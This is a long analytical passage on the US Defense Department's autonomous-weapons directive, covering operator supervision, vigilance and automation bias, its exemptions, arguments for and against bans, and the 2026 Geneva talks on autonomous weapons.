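The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the first version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, describes the 2023 version as the first major update in his commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz told reporters that the update made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Both descriptions are fair, since the central standard stayed the same but the exemption for supervised weapons grew.

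The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive. Senior officials sometimes talk as if a human in the loop were required, and Horowitz thinks this has discouraged the armed services from developing weapons that the directive allows. A separate policy keeps a human in the loop for nuclear weapons.

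The directive's requirements apply to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Engineers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. A weapon must also finish its attacks within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. The 2012 version limited only the period. The airfield battery could meet this requirement by switching itself off after ten minutes and not firing beyond a set distance.

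Other provisions concern the operator's display and training. The display must be easy for a trained operator to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and make clear how to switch functions on and off. The 2023 version adds that the display should show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

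Clear feedback should improve situation awareness, and knowing a weapon's limits should reduce automation bias. But the 2023 text does not address attention, fatigue or the length of a watch. Rigorous testing may even make operators less suspicious, since the West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser they believed had been thoroughly tested. That extra trust is reasonable, but it makes operators less likely to catch the errors that remain.

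The Pentagon's directive also has one under secretary oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy, but it sets no threshold for the people who supervise the machine. In the formula for wrongful attacks, this would limit *e*, the machine's error rate, but not *d* or *t*, the supervisor's chances of noticing an error and acting in time.

The directive counts human error and faulty human–machine interaction among the causes of failure. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), its predecessor did too. The directive requires the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a supervisor who vetoed every launch would not satisfy it. But it does not specify what level is acceptable.

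### Senior review

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

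In the first review, officials check the design and plans to confirm that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will stay within its limits on time and area, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon is fielded, the interface, training and doctrine must have been shown to allow appropriate judgment in use. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and the service must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's environment and use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

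The deputy secretary of defense can waive this process for urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that restriction, although a separate provision still requires lawyers to review every autonomous weapon the services acquire.

Even supporters of the policy disagree about how demanding the process is. The CSIS commentary calls it "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz calls it a "simple checklist" based on existing rules. Outsiders have little information to judge by. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed to undergo the review, according to Breaking Defense, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was staying quiet about such reviews nine months after the update.

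### The exemption for operator-supervised weapons

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, and the second is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The third is operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The fourth is operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations.

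The airfield battery belongs to the first of these supervised groups as long as people work at the airfield and an operator can stop the battery. Operator-supervised weapons qualify for the exemption only if they attack "materiel", meaning equipment. An aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside it, so the battery is exempt although a mistake could kill a helicopter's crew. The table shows how the battery's treatment depends on how its operators use it.

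| How the battery works | US category | Senior review | Failures that threaten the human safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can fire only at targets an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No | Automation bias |
| It defends a staffed airfield and fires unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Vigilance decrement, complacency, lack of time |
| It defends deployed drones and fires unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, since 2023 | The same |
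| It fires and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes | Poor judgment before activation |

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's general requirements and go through the ordinary weapons acquisition process. Officials should also document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding.

The 2012 exemption covered only the defence of staffed bases and the onboard defence of crewed ships and vehicles. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects, and the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels, for which the attack does not have to be urgent or overwhelming. That weakens the justification for skipping the review. There is also less at stake, since a delay in firing at incoming missiles may kill sailors on a crewed ship, whereas the navy may lose only the boat if it is uncrewed. Under the earlier rule for vetoes,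 a supervisor should also demand less evidence before stopping an attack when a needless veto would do less harm.

Networked defence also makes supervision depend on a communications link. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon is designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. The definition does not cover what the weapon must do when it loses contact with its operator.

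The definition is also unclear about how much ability to stop an attack the operator must have. In the earlier comparison of two batteries, the alert operator had a working abort button but, with only four seconds, no real ability to stop the attack. The bored operator had four minutes, which was enough time, but might not have been looking. On a strict reading, only the bored operator's battery would keep the exemption, while on a lenient reading both would.

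The exemption covers the situations in which a supervisor can check least. Suppose 20 objects approach the airfield within a minute, and one of them is a medical helicopter. A full veto took 18 seconds in the earlier time budget, so an operator who checked the tracks one by one would get through only three. Horowitz describes a similar situation with the Phalanx gun, which operators normally control directly but can switch to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. Between raids, operators have the opposite problem and may go hours with almost nothing to do.

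The phrase about unacceptable damage suggests a more modest job for the supervisor, which is to notice that the weapon has gone wrong and shut it down. The evidence on vigilance is less damaging to that job. Take the earlier case in which one software fault causes ten wrongful launches, and suppose the operator has the same chance *p* of catching each error before the missile hits. If the operator switches the battery off at the first error they catch, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

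(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)¹⁰

because each attack succeeds only if the operator has missed every error so far. With *p* at 0.48, as in the starting case of the earlier table, this comes to about 1.1. An operator who vetoed single launches and left the battery running would let 5.2 through. Even an inattentive operator with *p* at 0.24 would limit the damage to about 3.0 wrongful attacks instead of 7.6.

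These figures overstate the operator's ability to prevent errors. They treat each launch as an independent chance to intervene, but someone who is asleep for the first error will probably be asleep for the second. They also assume enough time between launches to act, which an overwhelming attack may not allow. Shutting down the battery after an error also doesn't help if its only error is firing on a single helicopter.

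Horowitz defends the exemption on the grounds that defensive weapons of this kind have existed for decades and that existing reviews are enough to make them safe. He does not argue that supervisors are reliable. He cites the Phalanx, which the navy has used since 1980, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. But the Patriot is also a defensive weapon with a long record, and its crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Long experience with the Phalanx is also a weak reason to exempt weapons that recognise targets in new ways or defend uncrewed boats.

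The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also relies on a person. Software may find, track and prioritise targets and point them out to an operator, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. An operator who accepts every suggestion within a second still formally makes that decision, so a weapon like the one in Article 36's example, where someone presses a button whenever a light comes on, could be exempt from the senior review. The separate requirement for appropriate judgment might rule such a weapon out, depending on what "appropriate" means.

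### Judgment before the launch

Horowitz wants the Pentagon to stop describing people as in, on or out of the loop, because these terms wrongly suggest continuous oversight of every weapon. In his account, appropriate judgment means that an accountable person makes an informed decision before the use of force. For example, a commander authorises the use of the Phalanx to protect the ship, and an operator decides when to switch it to automatic.

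In another of Horowitz's examples, an operator launches an air-to-air missile in an area where communications do not work. The missile turns on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks what it finds, and nobody can supervise or overrule it. Horowitz regards the launch as the same kind of human decision as firing an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, except that the new missile has a smarter seeker.

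The comparison leaves out a distinction in the directive. If an operator selects a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a missile that attacks only that flight is semi-autonomous. A missile that seeks any aircraft of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group". The person who fires this second missile may have decided carefully and still not know which aircraft it will hit. That matters a great deal near an airline route, but little where enemy bombers are the only aircraft for hundreds of miles.

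Horowitz thinks commanders can rely on autonomous weapons more easily when the battlefield is "cleaner", with fewer kinds of object to confuse. Software may be able to recognise warships and aircraft very accurately. An autonomous tank would meet a much greater variety of targets and circumstances, so it would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission. Deciding whether a person is a combatant would be harder still.

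The US government made the same point to the UN expert group in a 2018 working paper on human–machine interaction. It argued that the appropriate level of judgment differs between weapons, between operational contexts and even between functions of a single weapon. It also argued that computers perform some functions better than people. Requiring constant control could therefore make attacks less accurate. It could also make a weapon useless wherever an enemy jams its communications, and Horowitz expects jamming to cause this problem in any war in the Indo-Pacific.

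Research on vigilance supports part of this defence. If people are bad at watching for rare errors, their judgment may be better used in planning the mission and deciding whether to activate the weapon than in monitoring a screen for hours. But the research does not show that their decisions before launch are good enough to replace supervision after it.

The dispute with supporters of meaningful human control is also narrower than the rival phrases suggest. In a 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully. They added that operators should be properly trained and that the weapon should be designed and tested for effective control. The use of a missile that nobody can recall after launch could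 meet all of these conditions. Article 36 likewise accepted from the start that limits on time and area are a form of control, although it also wants timely intervention to remain possible.

### Objections to the standard

Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the 2023 directive with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could help the Pentagon develop autonomous weapons instead of adequately controlling their development. Horowitz would agree that it could help the Pentagon develop them, but he thinks the United States should want that. He hopes the senior review will make soldiers trust these weapons more, and complains that mistaken fears of bureaucracy have held the weapons back.

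Human Rights Watch also criticises the standard as vague. The glossary of the 2023 version defines "operator", "failure" and "unintended engagement", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Flexible wording can work when lawyers establish its meaning by applying it to cases, as they do with the "feasible" precautions required by the law of armed conflict. But this depends on people being able to see how others have decided similar cases, and the Pentagon does not publish its senior reviews. For exempt weapons, the three officials make no decision at all. Outsiders therefore cannot find out whether the Pentagon considers four seconds an appropriate time for a veto, or eight hours an appropriate shift. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would apply the same phrase to the use of AI in planning attacks, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does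 not define it either.

The stronger objection concerns the choice of "judgment" over "control", since "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". Suppose the battery's commander exercises good judgment, checking every flight plan before switching the battery on at noon, and a medical helicopter takes off on an emergency call five minutes later. The helicopter is safe only if the battery's settings happen to exclude it or if somebody notices and intervenes. DiNapoli, like Horowitz, wants to give up the vocabulary of the loop, but insists that human control must be meaningful.

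The directive's limits on time and area partly answer this objection, because fewer helicopters take off in ten minutes than in a day. But the limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend. A commander who intends to leave the battery running all day complies with this provision, and the other safeguards must handle anything that changes during that time.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

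On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the secretary of defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and requires annual reviews after that. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of its directives, still showed the 2023 version on 13 August. No newer text appears to be public as of early December, so it is unknown whether the new version will keep the exemption for supervised weapons. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

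The memorandum does not mention appropriate human judgment or operators who supervise weapons. It calls for faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to watch a system's operation and results, and to correct the system when necessary.

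This definition would be stricter than the current directive if it applied to each launch. Horowitz's missile could not meet it, since nobody can monitor or correct the missile in flight. The definition would require much less if it applied to a weapon over its whole service life. The air force could then study where its missiles went, fix the software and call the missile controllable. The battery would also meet the definition if its software were corrected the day after it shot down the helicopter. The current definition of an operator-supervised weapon at least requires that someone be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable.

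Outside experts have concentrated on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing categories instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change: software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, even if a separate drone or missile delivers the force. Depending on how the Pentagon defined the new category, some targeting software could then require senior review, and an operator's nominal approval of each target might no longer be enough to avoid it.

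A new text will also need people to carry it out. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach its guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample is small and the guidelines are not binding, but the directive also expects the services to monitor weapons after deployment.

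Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to buy defences against drones more quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that aims to reform the slow process for approving them. Many autonomous counter-drone weapons could qualify for the operator-supervised exemption, as the airfield battery does, and would then need only this ordinary approval. Bases under attack would benefit from getting them sooner. But if the services save time by leaving tired operators and long, quiet shifts out of the tests, they may not learn how well the supervision works until the weapons are in use.

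## Whether unreliable supervision supports a ban

US policy exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review because an operator can stop them, even if that operator has only a few seconds to act or is no longer watching. Supporters of a ban can argue that such an operator is worse than none, because people might mistake a weapon with a drowsy person at the screen for one under human control, a mistake they wouldn't make with an unattended weapon.

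### The case against a nominal veto

An operator has a nominal veto if they can formally stop an attack but have little chance of doing so in time. Even a nominal veto prevents a few wrongful attacks, so counting errors is a poor way to argue for prohibition. A better argument would be based on how the veto affects everyone else's decisions.

A commander who feels reassured that someone is watching the screen may run the battery closer to a flight path, as in the earlier example. Officials may approve the weapon more readily for the same reason.

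Giving an operator a veto also shifts blame onto the operator. Suppose an air-defense battery shoots down a medical helicopter, and the operator had 12 seconds and a working abort key but did nothing. The manufacturer can say that a person was in charge, and the commander can say that the safeguard was in place. But other people chose the length of the countdown and of the shift, and the operator may have had the least influence over the outcome.

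Finally, a veto makes it unclear whether a person or the software decided to fire. When a weapon fires unless someone objects, doing nothing counts as consent. An operator who examined 300 tracks and agreed with the software each time leaves the same record as one who was asleep the whole time. A government can therefore report 300 launches under human supervision without knowing how many of them a person judged.

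This argument does not depend on how often the machine is wrong, so it is hard to answer with better software. But it does not by itself justify a ban. A government could address the complaint by no longer describing the battery as supervised and by holding the commander who switched it on responsible for every launch. An argument for prohibition needs a further premise, either that machines should not make these decisions at all or that nobody can get them to do so safely enough.

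### Who argues for a ban, and on what grounds

The best-known advocates of a ban rely mainly on that addition.

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of human rights organisations founded in 2013. Trabucco and Heller write in *Beyond the Ban* that it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, and also those that target people, "even when used with human control". Its main objection is that letting machines use lethal force is incompatible with human dignity. The ban on targeting people would apply even if supervision were perfect, so unreliable supervision cannot be the reason for it. Unreliable supervision could support the ban on weapons without meaningful control, if a drowsy operator does not count as meaningful control.

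Human Rights Watch likewise wants to prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. Shortly before the review conference in November, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to new military technology. Research on vigilance might help identify weapons that lack control, but it is difficult to show that they lack it inherently. A four-second countdown may be a fixed feature of a weapon, but an operator's boredom depends mostly on how an armed force organises its shifts.

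The philosopher Peter Asaro argues from law and justice. Shany and Shereshevsky report his view that human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice, and that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Asaro also worries that in some situations nobody could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. If someone has to reflect before a weapon kills, an operator who lets the countdown expire while looking at a phone has not met the requirement. Psychology can show how often this happens, but it is not the source of the requirement.

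O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, argues from natural law, moral principles that governments cannot repeal or reinterpret. O'Connell, a law professor, gives several reasons for a ban:

- Even the programmers of learning software cannot predict what it will do, so it might kill indiscriminately or start a war.
- The law of armed conflict makes commanders oversee operations or face criminal liability, and the US standard of appropriate human judgment appears to fall short of this duty.
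- Machines have no conscience. O'Connell compares death by autonomous weapon to the slaughter of cattle by robots, and thinks respect for human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to kill is made.

None of these reasons concerns tired or overtrusting operators. But O'Connell endorses Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control, which include noticing unexpected changes and having time to deliberate, and adds that human involvement at this level "amounts to a ban". Wood complains that such demands are bans in disguise, while O'Connell is willing to call them a ban openly. The evidence on supervision therefore matters more to O'Connell's argument than O'Connell mentions, because the worse people are at noticing changes and deliberating in time, the fewer autonomous weapons can satisfy the conditions.

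O'Connell's argument about unpredictability applies more narrowly, to weapons that roam without regard to time or place and whose learning can override the limits set by their programmers. Neither the airfield battery nor the defensive guns that navies have used for decades have either of these features.

None of the four therefore rests the case mainly on human limits. Sharkey comes closer, since he rejects on-the-loop weapons partly because of how people reason under pressure. Disputes about vigilance thus pose little threat to the wider movement for a ban. If psychologists found that supervisors stay alert for eight hours, Asaro and O'Connell would have little reason to change their minds.

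### If machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers

A person too unreliable to supervise a weapon may also be too unreliable to aim one. In 2022, the legal scholars Trabucco and Heller pointed out that both sides of the debate ask whether machines will ever follow the law of war better than soldiers but focus almost entirely on the machines, and turned to research on the soldiers.

Noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and fear all make people worse at telling targets apart. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy tend to see an unknown vehicle as hostile, and people holding a gun are more likely to think others are holding guns. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 US armoured vehicles lost. Those shares are so high partly because the Iraqi army inflicted few losses, so they are a poor measure of how often soldiers make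 mistakes, but they do show that such mistakes are not rare accidents.

In one of their examples, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of people in an area from which the enemy had attacked before. The people were women and girls cutting grass with metal sickles. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers assumed they were men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns, and they killed one person and injured four.

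Trabucco and Heller think a machine might have done better. It would not have been tired or afraid, and carrying a gun would not have led it to mistake other objects for guns. They cite a security system for doorways that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 percent accuracy. But they accept that machines struggle to recognise objects in crowded cities and have worse judgement than people, and they conclude only that machines will eventually do better in some combat situations. They call for research that would list the mental tasks each legal rule requires and compare how well soldiers and machines perform them.

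Some of this overstates the machine's reliability. People pass through a doorway one at a time and at close range, and the system is still wrong about once in twenty. Software can also be biased toward classifying vehicles as hostile if most of the vehicles in its training images were hostile. But AI has improved a great deal since 2022, so the prediction is worth taking seriously.

If it is right, the effect of a ban depends on what replaces the banned weapon. In the earlier example, the supervised battery made 5.2 wrongful attacks per thousand. If a ban forced the airfield to rely on guns that soldiers aim themselves, and the soldiers wrongly fired 8 times per thousand attacks, the ban would add about three wrongful attacks per thousand. If they wrongly fired 3 times, it would prevent about two. Evidence that supervisors are inattentive does not show how often the soldiers would wrongly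 fire.

Trabucco and Heller also argue on moral grounds that if machines come to follow the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more deaths over fewer "simply because humans are doing the killing". They add that the duty to take all feasible precautions would then oblige states that have such machines to use them.

Supporters of a ban can reply that if a machine sees better than a soldier, it could advise the soldier instead of firing. Suppose a soldier would wrongly shoot in one case in ten and the machine in one case in twenty. If a shot requires both to agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case in 200. Automation bias removes this benefit, because a soldier who simply copies the machine will be wrong whenever it is, or one time in twenty. But that is still no worse than letting the machine fire alone. The experiments on bad advice therefore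 show that a human check can be worthless, but not that removing it would make anyone safer. The check takes time, so it suits a patrol watching people in a field better than a ship under missile attack.

The US government has argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. O'Connell objects that this argument concerns only how armies fight once a war has begun. A weapon that complied with every battlefield rule could still start an unlawful war. An air-defence battery might do so, for example, by shooting down a neighbouring country's aircraft during a tense peace. Still, if the battery makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would, the risk of starting a war this way also falls.

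### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky offer the most direct answer, because they assume that the machines do follow the law better. The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy soldiers but never obliges them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a machine that attacks every lawful target rules out this kind of restraint. They say war then becomes deadlier without anyone breaking the law, and people on the other side can no longer hope that someone will spare them.

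Shany and Shereshevsky do not treat this objection as absolute. If autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering, those benefits could outweigh the loss of choice, but a state that wanted to use the weapons would have to make a strong case. The objection would also weaken if engineers built machines that sometimes held back, although Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that any state plans to build them.

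Their argument gives little reason to oppose on-the-loop weapons. They define meaningful human control as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision, and they count a person on the loop as having it. When they discuss software that recommends targets, they add that the formal ability to choose is what matters. A soldier who tends to defer to the machine still has that ability, just as a soldier under pressure from comrades does. By the same reasoning, a drowsy operator with an abort key would also have meaningful human control.

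Requiring only a formal chance to intervene is hard to reconcile with their concern for the people being targeted. An operator who has four seconds to intervene and is looking away is unlikely to protect an enemy soldier. If Shany and Shereshevsky required a realistic chance, the evidence about supervisors would matter a great deal to their argument. As it stands, they give a reason to prohibit weapons that attack people without a supervisor, but almost none to prohibit the airfield battery.

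### Missile defences and weapons that wait for approval

The argument for banning weapons whose operators have only a nominal veto may rule out too much. In a heavy attack, the operators of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode have little more than a nominal veto. A ban on those grounds would require navies to give up this mode, leaving their crews less protected against missiles. Few governments would agree to that, and campaigners seldom ask for it.

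The obvious reply is to exempt defensive weapons that attack objects, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do. A missile closing on a ship at high speed is easier to identify than a person in a field, and it carries nobody. These are good reasons for the exemption, but neither concerns the supervisor. Anyone who accepts them concedes that a weapon can be acceptable even when its supervisor is nearly useless, so ineffective supervision alone cannot justify a ban. The exemption also needs limits, as the Patriot accidents show.

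If unreliable supervision is a reason to ban on-the-loop weapons, it might also be a reason to ban weapons that wait for human approval, such as an armed drone whose operator approves each strike on a computer's advice. The Patriot crews and the volunteers in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments made the final decision, and both groups trusted machines that were wrong.

An argument based on boredom and lack of time can support a ban limited to on-the-loop weapons, because a weapon that waits for approval does not attack if its operator is bored or late. Automation bias affects both arrangements, though, so anyone who bases a ban on it has to explain why the ban should not extend to software that recommends targets. This is a problem for supporters of the limited ban, because most of the experiments on targeting decisions concern automation bias. Guyot and Moyes avoid it because they also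 want a halt to such software.

### A ban on weapons that depend on a veto

A more modest conclusion is to ban only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want to prohibit those that target people, though neither bases this on the failings of supervisors. Trabucco and Heller oppose a general ban but reach a similar conclusion about today's machines. Where a machine cannot reliably tell who is a lawful target, they suggest letting it attack only things that are lawful targets "without question". They think a machine could recognise surrender from raised hands or a white flag, but the ICRC's examples suggest that surrender will often be harder to recognise than that.

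The evidence about supervision more directly supports a different ban, on any use of an autonomous weapon that is lawful only because someone is supposed to veto its mistakes. The test is whether a commander could lawfully switch the weapon on knowing that nobody would be watching. If so, the supervisor is an extra precaution, and it does not matter much that people supervise poorly. If not, the lives of people nearby depend on a safeguard that often fails. The table applies this test to some of the earlier examples.

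| Use | Lawful if nobody watches? | Under this ban |
|---|---|---|
| Battery runs for ten minutes over closed airspace | Probably | Allowed |
| Battery runs all day beside a route for medical helicopters | Probably not | Prohibited |
| Missile searches for warships far from any shipping lane | Probably | Allowed |
| Harpy searches for nine hours over land where radars may move next to schools | Probably not | Prohibited |
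| Sentry gun fires at soldiers who may surrender | No | Prohibited |

This rule would still allow the Phalanx to be used in a raid far from civilian traffic, and it would not restrict weapons that wait for approval. It also follows from the evidence without any further claim about dignity. The rule may not be new, since the ICRC already interprets the law as requiring commanders to judge every possible strike before activating a weapon. A treaty that stated this requirement would stop governments from using a supervisor to make up for gaps in the commander's judgment.

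Supporters of a broader ban reasonably object that the rule depends on a commander's plans, which outsiders cannot inspect, and that the same battery could be legal now and illegal an hour later. A ban on a whole class of weapons is easier to state and makes the weapons easier to stigmatise. It is not much easier to verify, though, because a software upgrade can make a weapon autonomous without changing how it looks.

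The narrower rule may also be too strict, because it would prohibit the all-day battery even if a supervisor with four minutes, a short shift and a good record of catching errors made it safe enough. Whether the rule should make an exception for such a supervisor depends on how much design and training can improve supervision.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The convention covers each kind of weapon in a separate protocol, which binds only the states that join it. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because several armed forces already rely on them.

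*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, describes the text the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. The group's "elements" apply to weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and time, so they do not cover a weapon whose operator actually decides each strike.

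For the weapons they cover, the elements set out measures that states should take to comply with the law of war:

- keep the weapon under responsible human command and control
- put suitable limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
- make it possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon where feasible
- guard against biased data and AI models, and against automation bias

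The elements add that responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine. This rules out blaming the machine for a wrongful attack, but a commander could still blame the operator. Automation bias is the only failure of supervisors that the elements list. Because they call for deactivation only "where feasible", they could also permit a weapon too fast for anyone to stop.

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots had hoped for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The expert group agreed on neither bans nor specific restrictions and, according to the ICRC, only confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict had wide support but did not reach the final text.

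The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November had to decide what to do with the elements. Governments had already proposed very different plans.

| Plan | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of member states | 25 days in 2027 |
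| Further proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | A document whose legal status is still open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

In its working paper, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, that suitable use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology changed. Trabucco and Heller want researchers to test the claim about civilians. The seven governments that asked for a protocol said diplomats should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating instead of repeating the discussion.

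On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states supporting binding rules at 98. Trabucco and Heller had counted nearly 70 supporters of a treaty ban in 2022. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a state can want binding rules without wanting a ban.

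The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The talks ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will instead turn its elements into a full document on how the law of war applies to these weapons, and recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol. This goes further than its previous mandate, which was only to assemble the elements, but 日本時事新聞 notes that the decision does not contain the word "negotiate".

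Accounts of the result differ mainly in emphasis. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) leads with the agreement, while ABC News reports that efforts to establish rules had "run aground". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while campaigners including Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but said the large majority in favour of negotiating had sent a strong signal.

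The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027. It too must work by consensus, so any government that rejects binding rules can keep a recommendation for a protocol out of the group's 2028 report. The majority could write a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.

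## Whether stricter design and training rules can repair supervision

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) reports that the US Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice. Their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and they had too little training. Even an alert crew might have failed under those conditions. If supervision fails because of bad design, states can keep the weapon and improve the supervisor's job. This view rejects premise 4 of the argument for a ban, that nobody can repair supervision well enough.

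Puscas wrote the report for UNIDIR after interviewing eight experts. Much of its evidence comes from cars, air traffic control and other civilian automation, so it is more useful for identifying remedies that might help than for estimating how much they would help.

### Helping the operator notice and understand

To veto an action, an operator must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Prompts are meant to help the operator notice. One expert suggested messages that remind the operator to check the system's status, and a UK Ministry of Defence report proposed keeping operators engaged by having them search for particular objects or anomalies. Reminders have not yet been shown to work. The chimes in the second MIT drone experiment made no significant difference, though the students taking part were seldom distracted anyway.

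An alert about a doubtful track gives the operator more information than a reminder does. Puscas describes interfaces that tell the operator when the software's confidence is low or it needs input. But such alerts also produce false alarms. Suppose the airfield battery flags 80 percent of its errors and 5 percent of its correct attacks. If 10 attacks in 1,000 are errors, the operator gets 8 real warnings and about 50 false ones, so about one in seven is real. If only one attack in 1,000 is an error, about one warning in 63 is real, and the operator will probably learn to dismiss them. The software also can't flag errors it makes with high confidence, and the operator may take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

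Mica Endsley, another of the experts, thinks operators stay alert when they have meaningful work. The battery's operator could classify each track before seeing the software's label, which should also reduce automation bias. But this takes several seconds per track, so nobody could keep up with 20 objects in a minute.

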